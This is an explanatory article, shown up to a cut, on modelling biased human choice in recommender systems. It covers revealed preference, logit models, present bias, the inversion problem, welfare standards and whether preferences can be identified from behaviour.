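# Learning Models of Biased Human Choice for Recommender Systems

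## Recommenders, choice data and biased choice

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and ranks items for a user, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Recommenders order the posts in a social media feed and choose which films to show on a streaming service and which products to suggest beside a shopping basket. They learn from what people click, watch, skip and buy. This behaviour differs systematically from what people want, and a growing body of research tries to account for the differences in models fitted to choice data. Many of its tools come from economics, where researchers were debating a theory of choice long before recommenders existed.

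### How a recommender learns

Each time a feed loads, the platform logs which items it displayed (the impressions) and how the user responded to each, such as by clicking, liking, watching for forty seconds or doing nothing. Measured use of this kind is called engagement. The platform then fits a scoring function, written s(u, i, c) in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026), which predicts the value of recommending item i to user u in context c, such as the time of day and the device. One older method, which still illustrates the idea well, gives every user and every item a list of some 20 to 100 numbers learned from past interactions. It scores a pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. One entry may come to track a film's place between comedy and drama, even though no one specified that feature in advance. Neural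 networks now compute the scores using far more information. The recommender then sorts the items by score and displays the top ones.

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so outsiders can follow these steps in a working system. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release. The For You timeline starts from about 1,700 candidate posts, and filters remove those that are too old or that the viewer has already seen. For each remaining post, a model then predicts the probability of each of 15 actions by the viewer, such as liking, replying to or reposting it. The post's base score is a weighted sum of these probabilities. The documentation published with X's newer code (X, 2026) describes the same kind of weighted sum, with negative weights on actions such as blocking the author or reporting the post.

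The company picks the weights, and changing them can reorder posts even when the viewer's behavior stays the same. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives the earlier values as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, and reports that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking post A, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 2% chance of reposting it, and for post B the chances are 4%, 1.5% and 1%. Counting only these three actions, the old weights give A a score of 0.205 and B 0.233, so B ranks first. With the reply at 5.0 and the other two weights unchanged, A scores 0.120 and B 0.105, so A ranks first.

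Users' choices become training data for the recommender. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes this cycle formally. At each step, the recommender scores the items and lists the k highest, and the user chooses from the list or independently of it. From time to time, the system retrains on the enlarged record. The record therefore overrepresents items that earlier versions of the model ranked highly. In a table of clicks, an item that nobody saw looks the same as an item that nobody liked, because neither has any clicks. De Pasquale and colleagues list this problem as exposure bias and point out that small distortions compound as the cycle repeats. Impressions matter as much as clicks for fitting a model of choice, because without them the analyst does not know the choice set, which is the options the user saw.

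### Revealed preference

Treating a click as a sign of what the user wants assumes revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. The idea goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who complained in the journal *Economica* in 1938 that even the most modern analysis of demand still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". Utility is an inner quantity of satisfaction that nobody can observe, and Samuelson wanted a theory of the consumer based only on purchases. The core of his theory is a consistency condition that someone who picks A when B is available should not pick B on another occasion when A is available. According to lecture notes by the economist Alan Isaac, Samuelson had come to accept by 1947 that the utility and revealed preference approaches could complement each other, and later writers stressed that the two are equivalent.

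The claim so far concerns only consistency. For recommenders, it also matters whether the ranking recovered from a person's choices measures that person's interests. Consistency does not imply this, because people can make the same mistake repeatedly. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would rationalise what someone did, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They observe that economists almost always treat the two as identical. This is often harmless, as when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla and the parlour serves chocolate. But *Debiasing or regularisation?* describes how the consensus broke down after behavioural research found systematic patterns in choice that are inconsistent or that depend on features of the situation with no bearing on anyone's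 welfare.

Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues argued in *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) that designers of algorithms kept the assumption anyway, partly because behaviour provides so much data. But *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that high-volume signals over-represent fast, emotional reactions, so a model trained on them learns more about what people react to than about what they would choose after some thought.

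### The logit model

The click predictor in a feed usually scores items one at a time. X does so on purpose: its ranking model processes each post without reference to the other candidates, which keeps the scores stable and lets the system store them. A choice model starts from the whole choice set and divides the probability among the options in it. The standard one is the logit model, in which an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its utility. For an option i in a choice set C,

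$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j \in C} e^{u_j}}$$

Here u is utility in a weaker sense than the one Samuelson objected to. It is a number for how strongly the option attracts the chooser. In applied work it is usually a weighted sum of the option's features, such as price or length, and fitting the model means finding the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, give the usual explanation of the formula. Each time a person chooses, they add a new random amount to every option's utility and take the option with the highest total. If the random amounts have a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly. The randomness may be real fluctuation in taste, or it may come from people's imperfect knowledge of their own desires.

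For example, a viewer might see a documentary with utility 1.61, a comedy clip with utility 1.10 and football highlights with utility 0.69. The exponentials of these utilities are about 5, 3 and 2, which add up to 10, so the choice probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. Only differences in utility matter, since adding the same amount to all three doesn't change the probabilities. If the documentary is removed, the probabilities become 60% for the comedy clip and 40% for the football highlights, which is the same three-to-two ratio as before.

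The assumption that this ratio stays constant is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Real choices often violate it through context effects, in which the other options shown change the relative appeal of two items. In one hotel-booking dataset, Tomlinson and Benson found that users who saw more hotels marked "on sale" were willing to pay more, but stressed that this is a correlation.

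### Random error and bias

The viewer in the example likes the documentary best but picks something else half the time. This is random error, which the logit model easily accounts for. Over 100 independent choices, the documentary's observed share typically differs from 50% by about five percentage points, and over 10,000 by about half a point. The utilities that an analyst calculates from the shares also vary less as the number of choices grows.

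Suppose the platform now puts the comedy clip in the top slot every evening, and that the slot has the same effect as adding 1.00 to the clip's utility.

| Item | Utility | Choice probability | Probability with the clip always on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 1.61 | 50% | 33% |
| Comedy clip | 1.10 | 30% | 54% |
| Football highlights | 0.69 | 20% | 13% |

An analyst who fits a plain logit model to the last column will conclude that the viewer prefers the clip to the documentary. Even ten million more evenings of data will shrink the error bars without correcting the mistake. The viewer's choice shows a bias, which is a systematic, predictable difference between what a person chooses and what they would want on reflection.

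Beshears and colleagues apply the same distinction to whole populations. If people choose what is best for them, with errors that average about zero, the average choice is informative about what people want, though it hides how they differ. If the errors tend in one direction, they bias the average. Their example is workers who hold retirement savings in their own employer's stock. In surveys, workers on average rated that stock as less risky than a diversified fund, so their average portfolio reflects this misunderstanding.

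*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that explains the smoking as preference plus noise will correctly predict that the person will smoke tomorrow but get their values wrong.

### Three families of bias

Present bias is extra weight on immediate rewards. Economists model it by multiplying all later costs and rewards by a factor β below 1. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin suppose that virtually everyone asked on 1 February would choose seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April over eight hours on 15 April. When 1 April arrives, most people are apt to put the work off and accept the extra hour. Present bias also leads people to take pleasures sooner, and O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of seeing a movie.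 In an online example, Morewedge and colleagues describe streaming subscribers who fill their watch lists with highbrow films but end up watching the lowbrow shows that the algorithm recommends. The viewing log records these immediate choices rather than the ones subscribers saved to their lists for a later evening.

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by how the same options are described or displayed. On many video services, the next episode starts unless the viewer stops it; on others, the viewer must press play. Both designs offer the same two options but may lead to different amounts of viewing. The best data on defaults come from outside recommenders, from four American companies that changed how employees joined a retirement savings plan. Beshears and colleagues report that when new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were in the plan six months after joining the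 firm. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. A model trained only on the sign-up data would infer that people care little about saving, while one trained only on the automatic enrollment data would infer that they care a lot. The size of the effect doesn't show why the default mattered, since some employees put off a switch they meant to make and others may have taken the default as advice.

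A heuristic is a simple rule that people use instead of weighing all the options. A shopper looking for headphones might read down the results and buy the first acceptable pair. Suppose the shopper likes three pairs equally and buys each one with probability one half on reaching it. The top pair then sells 50% of the time, the second 25% and the third 12.5%. A logit model fitted to these purchases would estimate the top pair's utility to be 1.39 higher than the third's. If the shop reversed the list, the apparent preference would reverse too.

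Stopping early is often sensible because reading on takes time. Beshears and colleagues count 8,454 mutual funds on the American market at the end of 2005. Nobody compares that many, and looking only at one company's funds is a way to cope. This creates a problem for the analyst, because the log lists items further down as displayed even though the user never really considered them.

These families overlap. The top slot is a feature of the display, and hurried readers also start there, so extra clicks on it could come from either source.

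### Naive and sophisticated users

People with the same present bias can behave quite differently depending on whether they are sophisticated, meaning they foresee their own later lapses, or naive, meaning they don't. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two invented diners who would both rather eat at a vegetarian café than at a donut shop. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the café, which leads past a donut shop, and she gives in when she gets close to it. Beth, who is sophisticated, expects that she would give in too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer who assumes that both simply act on their preferences will wrongly infer that Alice prefers donuts, and may infer that Beth prefers the longer walk.

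A naive user opens an app every evening expecting to spend five minutes and is surprised each time to spend longer, while a sophisticated user anticipates this and sets a time limit or deletes the app. O'Donoghue and Rabin treat such self-imposed restrictions as evidence of sophistication, because someone who expected to behave well tomorrow would have no reason to want fewer options. They also think that most people are partly naive and partly sophisticated: they know they have a self-control problem but underestimate it.

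In their model of an activity that a person does exactly once, sophistication, meaning foresight about one's own self-control problems, reduces procrastination over unpleasant tasks. When the activity is immediately pleasant, however, sophistication can lead people to give in sooner, because someone who expects to give in later has less reason to hold out now. A naive person, who wrongly expects to resist tomorrow, may wait longer.

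### Prediction, motives and welfare

Even so, a recommender can predict well. If the comedy clip gets 54% of choices when it is in the top slot, a model that forecasts 54% is accurate, whether or not it separates the viewer's liking for comedy from the effect of the slot. Accurate predictions of biased choices therefore don't show whether a system represents the person's values, beliefs and aims, and the impulse or habit that may override them. It might have learned only the pattern of choices that these motives produced on the screens and at the hours recorded in the log.

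The other open question is how such a model affects users when it decides what they see. User welfare means how well off a user is by some stated standard, such as reflective judgement or later satisfaction. Engagement is at best a proxy for it. Suppose a model has learned that a viewer nearly always accepts another episode late at night and regrets it in the morning. That prediction is equally accurate whether a service uses it to offer the episode or to hold it back until the next day.

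## Deciding what the model should recover

Anyone who builds a choice model for a recommender must first decide whether it should predict the next click, infer the motive behind it, or estimate how well off the user will be after following a recommendation. All three use the same log, so they are easy to confuse, and a team that has only checked its click predictions may believe it has measured preferences.

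### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the confusion with an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders food to match. It keeps milk in stock and orders samples of unfamiliar foods that the owner turns out to like. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos, and manages it by keeping a few small bags in the house and never buying a large one. Since the Doritos always disappear, the pantry orders more of them, in larger and larger bags, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. The pantry was supposed to learn the owner's preferences but only learned what the owner would eat. Greed can't explain the failure, because Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the manufacturer's only goal is a pantry that people enjoy in the long term, so that they buy another or tell their friends.

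They call this an inversion problem because the goal depends on a mental state that the data don't contain, so the analyst has to infer it from behaviour. They compare it to sonar. A submarine commander measures how long a sound takes to echo back. To turn that time into a distance, she needs the speed of sound, which depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. An echo after two seconds means an object is 1,500 metres away if sound travels at 1,500 metres per second, but 1,450 metres away if it travels at 1,450. A thousand more pings would measure the echo time more precisely but wouldn't resolve the 50-metre difference. Just as sonar relies on physics to link echo time to distance, the analyst has to rely on psychology to link clicks to mental states. That link takes the form of a bias model, the part of a choice model that describes how a person's values turn into choices.

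More behavioural data has the same limitation. Suppose two viewers open every celebrity clip in their feeds, one with pleasure and the other with mild self-disgust. If they behave alike at every hour and on every screen, a longer log will improve the forecasts for both, but we still couldn't distinguish them. The log also often lacks the variable that would help. Radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift, yet Kleinberg and colleagues know of no algorithm for automating medical judgement that accounts for fatigue. Developers of such algorithms typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

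Platforms already combine several signals, as X does in its weighted sum of predicted actions, but Kleinberg and colleagues argue that adding signals and tuning the weights does not solve the problem. A navigation program can balance a short route against low fuel use because it has figures for both, whereas in an inversion problem the quantity of interest is missing from the data. Suppose a user's liking for gossip clips scores 8 on some scale when judged by how often they open them and 6 when judged by how often they finish them, but on reflection the user would put it at 4. Any ordinary average of the two scores lies between 6 and 8. Doubling the finishing score and subtracting the opening score would give 4, but an engineer who has only the two scores has no reason to pick those weights.

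### Working back from behaviour

The gap between 8 and 6 is still informative. Clicking tends to be fairly automatic, while finishing an article or commenting on it is more deliberate, and psychologists have validated ways to measure the difference. Kleinberg and colleagues propose comparing these behaviours across types of content. Where they differ widely, predicted engagement is a poor guide to what the user wants.

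The next step is to model how the bias shrinks as behaviour becomes more deliberate. If opening a clip has an automaticity of 1 and finishing it 0.5, a straight line through the two scores reaches 4 at zero. If the line flattens out below 0.5, the answer might be 5.5, and if it steepens, 3 or less. The log contains no behaviour at zero automaticity, so the shape of the line has to come from theory. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that psychological theories mostly predict the direction of an effect, whereas this calculation requires its size. Using the score from the more deliberate behaviour would give 6, which is closer than the score from opening the clip but still wrong. An automatic response is also not necessarily mistaken. In familiar, predictable situations it can be better than a deliberate one, and a viewer who skips a dull video within half a second may be judging it well.

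Their second proposal is to learn the mapping on a small sample. The platform encourages some users to think about what they want, asks them, and works out which combination of clicks, completions and comments best matches their answers. It then applies that combination to everyone with similar observable characteristics. For example, surveyed pantry owners aged 50 might later wish they had kept to a few Doritos a week, while teenage athletes might have fewer regrets. The pantry could then treat other owners in each group accordingly, if the relationship holds outside the sample. Researchers can also use a small study to learn which extra variable is worth recording for everyone, as an audit of Facebook did with the race or religion of the friend who posted.

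This method treats survey answers as what the model should recover, so it is only as good as those answers. Morewedge and colleagues caution that people often can't explain their preferences. Someone can know that the nachos look better, for example, without knowing how they reached that judgement. The researchers recommend models that combine stated and revealed preferences, and they advise against replacing behaviour with surveys altogether.

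Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that a partial inversion is useful. Eye-tracking studies of web search measured how far people favour results near the top, and search engines improved their rankings by allowing for the possibility that a high result gets clicks even when it is worse than those below it. This did not require a model of the rest of the searcher's mind. In the gossip example, the model's estimate might be a range from 3 to 6. That would be enough to stop a recommender from treating the clips as an 8, but not precise enough to determine how many to show. As of 2023, Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no formal technique that combined psychological theory with machine learning to carry out the whole inversion.

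### Which preferences count

These remedies assume that the analyst knows what to recover. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences in a footnote as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and concede that no one can hope to measure "true" preferences. Economists and philosophers have argued for two decades about whether such deliberate choice is the right standard. Their views differ on cases like that of a user who opens a video app at 11 p.m., watches short clips until 1 a.m. and says the next day that it was too long.

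If reflective preferences count, the remark outweighs the two hours of viewing. Psychologists often contrast fast, automatic thinking (System 1) with slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), and *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* recommends surveys and structured prompts to bring out System 2 preferences. The builder then knows to shorten the sessions, but not by how much.

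A harder problem is that people's mood and bodily state can also affect their reflective judgements. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, cite a field experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack such as a Mars bar than those who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Likewise, a user may overrate sleep when tired at breakfast and underrate it on a Friday evening. A builder who wants reflective judgements should collect them at several times of day and check whether they agree.

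Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defend a view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* that would not count the remark as evidence, because it isn't a choice. They write that standard economics relies on revealed preference "because economic data come in this form" (quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, 2015). They argue that only a person's choices, not a medical examination, can reveal that person's aversion to risk. According to Noahpinion, they don't object to economists taking ideas from psychology, but they do object to using psychological findings to test economic models or to set up new standards of welfare, such as happiness. Econlib (2006) accepts the underlying logic, that a study of cats can't refute a theorem about prime numbers, but criticises them for coming close to separating economics from psychology by definition.

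If only choices count as evidence, the evidence about the late-night viewer is a long run of decisions to keep watching. Later installing a blocker or turning off autoplay is also a choice, and an economist could use it to model the user as someone who would rather not have clips within reach at night, without asking how the user feels. This rule has some appeal for a platform because it prevents engineers from imposing their own idea of a well-spent evening. But many people who regret their late nights never install a blocker or turn off autoplay, because of inertia or because they don't know the setting exists. An analyst who looks only at choices will wrongly conclude that they are content.

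### Conflicting and suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, also base welfare on choice, but allow choices to conflict. They describe each decision by the options available and an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect behaviour but that a planner treats as irrelevant to the evaluation. Examples are when someone chooses and which option is the default. Option x is better than option y, written x P* y, if the person never picks y when x is available, whatever the condition. If the person sometimes picks x and sometimes y when both are available, neither is better. The relation has no cycles, even when someone's choices are very erratic, so a planner can always use it to look for improvements.

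Suppose the late-night viewer has a present bias of β = 0.8, the extra clips are worth 10 at the moment of watching, and a good night's sleep is worth v the next day. At noon both rewards lie in the future, so β shrinks them equally and the viewer plans to stop early whenever v is above 10. At 11 p.m. the clips are immediate, so the viewer compares 10 with 0.8v and stops only if v is above 12.5.

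- If v is 14, the user chooses sleep at both times, and sleep is better.
- If v is 9, the user chooses the clips at both times, and the clips are better.
- If v is 11, the user plans to sleep and then watches, and Bernheim and Rangel's relation does not rank the two.

Advocates of reflective preference would favor the noon plan in the last case. Bernheim and Rangel describe an argument for each choice. The earlier one avoids the lapse of self-control, but people may appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them and overthink it in advance. Asking the user which choice should count doesn't settle this, because the user has to answer before the evening begins, so the answer is also a choice made in advance.

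They narrow the gap by discarding suspect choices, those in which the person misperceived the options through inattention, poor memory or a faulty forecast. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, but this isn't evidence that they want to be hit by a car. They define a mistake as a suspect choice that contradicts the person's choices in situations that aren't suspect.

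In the clips example, whether the later choices count depends on the reason behind the user's remark the next day. If the user lost track of time and thought it was still 11.30, those choices are suspect and the analyst can drop them, but if the user saw the clock and carried on, the analyst keeps them, however much the user regrets them. A platform that follows Bernheim and Rangel should therefore ask users what they noticed and understood, because regret alone is weak evidence that a choice was a mistake. For drug addiction, they use neuroscience to argue that cues linked to the drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, and they discard choices made in the presence of those cues. Discarding choices made under autoplay on the same grounds would require comparable evidence.

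### Later experience

Another option is to judge the evening by how it turned out. The next day's remark is a judgment of the whole episode, so it doesn't show how the user felt during it, and they may have enjoyed nearly every clip. Ratings collected every twenty minutes could be high all evening and then drop sharply the next morning. To combine these ratings, the analyst needs a rule for weighing two hours of amusement against a bad day at work.

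Self-reports also depend on what people are thinking about when they answer. Infante and colleagues describe "focusing illusions", in which people judging their lives as a whole give extra weight to whatever has their attention. A questionnaire that begins with sleep would probably make the late night look worse than one that begins with favourite clips. In a later essay, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim suggests that people may add up the many sides of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. If so, the survey partly creates the total it reports. He still finds self-reports useful as a guide to what people would choose if they were correctly informed, when no one can observe such a choice. Recommenders could use them this way, because few users ever face an explicit choice between another hour of clips and an hour of sleep.

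### When there may be nothing to recover

Infante and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They criticise what they call "preference purification", the practice of treating context-dependent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without them. In their view, this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and no one has explained how that inner agent reasons. They don't think System 2, or deliberate thinking, can fill the role, because it evolved later than automatic thinking and seems mainly to support it. There is therefore little reason to expect it to produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself.

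In their cafeteria thought experiment, an ordinary man called Joe takes cream cake or fruit, depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If no calculation settles which matters more, he makes no error by taking whichever is in front. A SuperReasoner with a video app might similarly watch another clip when autoplay is on and go to bed when it is off. The model was meant to recover the user's correct bedtime, which might not exist.

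This objection affects a common use of fitted bias models. Infante and colleagues discuss a 2001 proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, guided only by the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits a model with parameters for known biases, such as a distorted response to probabilities, then resets those parameters to their unbiased values and chooses accordingly. Someone who estimates β = 0.8 for a viewer and then recommends as if β were 1 does the same thing. Infante and colleagues reply that such a fit shows only that people choose as if they misjudged the probabilities. Subjects in the experiments behind these models have just heard the correct probabilities and could presumably repeat them, so a parameter can improve predictions without measuring an error.

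*The Econ within or the Econ above*, a later defence of purification, does not assume an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, usually understood as coherence among a person's attitudes, and makes no claim about a flawless reasoning process. This answers the complaint about missing psychology, but coherent attitudes may still not determine whether the second hour of clips was worth the lost sleep.

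Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell an identical product under confusing tariffs, it is reasonable to assume that customers want to pay less. The same is true of a shopper who buys the more expensive of two listings for the same headphones. The clips have no such objective ranking, but if a user keeps setting limits and calls late sessions too long at every hour and in every mood, their judgments are consistent enough for a builder to act on. If the user's judgment changes with the day of the week, a precise estimate of their "true" preference mostly reflects the model's assumptions.

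For such cases Infante and colleagues suggest the more modest term "regularisation". An economist who maps unemployment has to give every job seeker one home address, although some have two and others none, and no one assumes the map shows where those people really live. A recommender's builder could likewise set β to 1 as a stated convention, without claiming to have found the user's true preferences. Sugden has also proposed judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people, without reference to preferences. By that standard, the video app does well if the user can easily stop, turn off autoplay or set a limit, whatever time they go to bed.

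### Matching the target to the use

Click prediction is enough when only the behaviour matters and conditions will stay the same, as when a company estimates how many video streams its servers must carry at 1 a.m. Kleinberg and colleagues agree that a platform whose only goal is engagement has no inversion problem. The model needs to recover motives when its builder plans to change something the behaviour depended on. A model trained only on data collected with autoplay on can't separate a taste for clips from the effect of the default, so its forecasts may fail once someone turns autoplay off.

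Even with a perfect account of the late-night viewer's motives, designers must still decide whether to serve the viewer's enjoyment of the clips, their wish to sleep or their tendency to drift along with autoplay if the goal is to improve welfare. The answer can vary within one product. The pantry can keep predicting how much milk its owner will drink without treating empty Doritos bags as reliable evidence of what the owner wants.

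| Target | When to use it | What the builder must measure | Result for the late-night viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next click | The forecast is the goal, and the display and options will stay the same | Impressions, responses and context | Another clip is likely |
| Motive | The display, default or timing will change, or someone needs to know why users choose as they do | Behaviours that differ in automaticity; choices under varied displays and hours; a small survey | Separates liking for clips from impulse and autoplay |
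| Welfare: reflective judgement | Users' considered views stay steady across hours and moods | Judgements before and after use, at several times of day | A shorter session |
| Welfare: choices alone | The operator will not go beyond what users do | Viewing, plus limits, blockers and changed settings | No problem unless the user acts to restrict viewing |
| Welfare: choices minus suspect ones | The operator will overrule only misinformed choices | The same choice at different times and defaults; what users noticed and understood | No ranking if plan and action conflict, unless the user lost track of time |
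| Welfare: later experience | The main effects come after use, and users can report them | Repeated ratings during and after use, and a rule for combining them | Depends on how the fun weighs against the tiredness |

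## Checking whether the data can separate preference from bias

To recover a user's motives or welfare, a builder needs data that can distinguish between different explanations of the user's behavior. An unknown quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind being collected would narrow it to a single value. If it is not identified, several values will fit equally well no matter how much data is logged.

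The comedy clip, for example, always had the top slot, with a utility of 1.10 and a slot effect of 1.00. An analyst who sees only those evenings can work out the total of 2.10, relative to the other items, but can't tell how much of it comes from the slot. A utility of 2.10 with no slot effect fits the data equally well, as does a utility of 0.10 with a slot effect of 2.00. Suppose the platform now gives the top slot to the football highlights on some evenings. If the clip's utility is 1.10, viewers will choose about three clips for every five documentaries. If it is 2.10, they will choose about eight for every five, and if it is 0.10, only about one. A few hundred such evenings can be enough to show which of the three utilities is correct.

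Some ambiguity is harmless, such as the constant that an analyst can add to every utility in a logit model. Other ambiguity disappears once the analyst sees the person in more situations, as with the slot. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a third kind, which can remain even after the analyst has seen the person in every possible situation.

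### Planners and rewards

Their work belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers someone's goals from their behaviour. They model a person as a reward and a planner. The reward represents what the person wants, as a number between −1 and 1 for each action in each situation. The planner is the rule that turns rewards into actions, so it contains all the person's biases and lapses. It is the most general form of a bias model. A planner and a reward fit the person if applying the planner to the reward produces the person's behaviour.

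Armstrong and Mindermann then assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so sample size is not a concern. Even so, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward.

The four accounts below describe a user who always opens clips and never opens documentaries. The first three are the "degenerate" pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann construct for any behaviour. In the last, which a psychologist might offer, the documentary's reward comes the next day, and the user multiplies it by a present-bias factor β of 0.8, which makes it worth 0.48 at the moment of choice.

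| Account of the user | Reward for a clip | Reward for a documentary | How the user chooses | What would serve the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | Opens clips whatever the rewards are | Nothing makes any difference |
| Greedy planner | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest immediate reward | Clips |
| Anti-greedy planner, reversed reward | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Anything except clips |
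| Present-biased planner | 0.5 | 0.6, the next day | Shrinks later rewards by a fifth | Documentaries |

All four accounts predict the same clicks. The third, in which someone hates clips and reliably does the worst thing for themselves, sounds absurd only because of what we already know about people, since nothing in the log counts against it. A system that acts on a wrong guess could do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards and conclude that, whatever the system does, it can't rule out a reward function under which its shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

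### Why simplicity doesn't help

The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward together.

For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The degenerate pairs come very close to that minimum. For the clip user, the behaviour is "open the clip", the indifferent planner is "ignore the reward and open the clip", and the greedy pair is "score 1 for a clip and take the highest score". The present-biased account is longer because it must specify two rewards, a delay and a discount factor. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to a program's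 length, so choosing the simplest pair can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the last step, that sensible accounts of real people are long, but don't prove it. One of their examples is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a shopper would have to give the size of every such effect. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Slovic and Tversky in which participants gave different answers about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible account of a person therefore also contains information about whoever judges that person's choices.

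Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and restrict their claim to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number, are short. This exception doesn't help a builder much, because designing the special language would require already knowing the sensible account.

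### Normative assumptions

Separating preference from bias requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour that nobody could derive from observation alone. Two examples are "A shopper who pays more for identical headphones has made a mistake" and "People who set a time limit usually mean it."

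The theorem also applies to remedies that rely on surveys and app blockers, because it assumes knowledge of everything a person would do, including installing a blocker or telling a researcher "I watched too much". The anti-greedy planner fits these actions as well as it fits clicks. Treating the survey answer as a report of the person's interests is therefore an assumption, though often a good one.

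People judge one another's goals and irrational choices every day, and they often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans must share assumptions that they didn't learn purely from watching behaviour. Someone building a recommender system can write down some of these assumptions and use them, as long as the assumptions are open to challenge.

Evidence about how someone reached a choice can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a full house who calls a bet. She may want the money and have worked out her odds from her cards, or she may want her opponent to win and have judged from his confident betting that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Someone who could follow her reasoning would know whether she had relied on her cards or his betting, provided they knew what each step represented. Click logs contain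 little evidence of users' reasoning.

### When a biased user looks unbiased

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a narrower result that is harder to dismiss as a logical trick than the degenerate pairs, because both accounts of the user are ordinary.

Their user repeatedly chooses among items whose success rates are unknown at first, and learns from experience. Before each choice, the user draws a random guess at each item's success rate from their current beliefs and takes the item with the highest guess, a method called Thompson sampling. The user may have a fixed distortion: a success feels good with probability u, and a failure feels good with probability v. An item with true success rate μ then appears to succeed at the rate

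$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

Suppose documentaries leave a viewer satisfied the next day on 80% of evenings and clips on 40%. An evening that will leave the viewer satisfied feels good at the time with probability 0.3, and one that won't feels good with probability 0.9. Documentaries then feel good at a rate of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.42, and clips at 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.66. A viewer who learns accurately from these feelings comes to favour clips, which are less likely to satisfy the next day.

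For a second viewer with no distortion, documentaries might really succeed 42% of the time and clips 66%. If both viewers start with the same beliefs, their first choices have the same probabilities. Whatever they choose is equally likely to feel good to either viewer, so their beliefs change in the same way and their second choices also have the same probabilities. The same is true of every later choice, so no method that uses only their actions can separate them. In simulations by Biechy and colleagues, standard classifiers and the best possible statistical rule all identified the biased users with about 50% accuracy, no better than chance, after as many as 800 choices.

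A recommender that serves clips is right about the second viewer, but the first viewer has 40 fewer satisfying evenings in every 100. The observer here doesn't see how the evening turned out or how it felt. When Biechy and colleagues also gave a simulated observer the true outcomes, it could distinguish the two types of viewer.

### A test for confirmation bias

Biechy and colleagues also study confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence that contradicts their expectations. In the model, successes always register, but the probability that a failure registers as a failure is at most C(1 − m)^p, where m is the success rate the user expects. With C = 1 and p = 2, someone who expects an item to succeed half the time notices at most 25% of its failures, and someone who expects 90% notices at most 1%.

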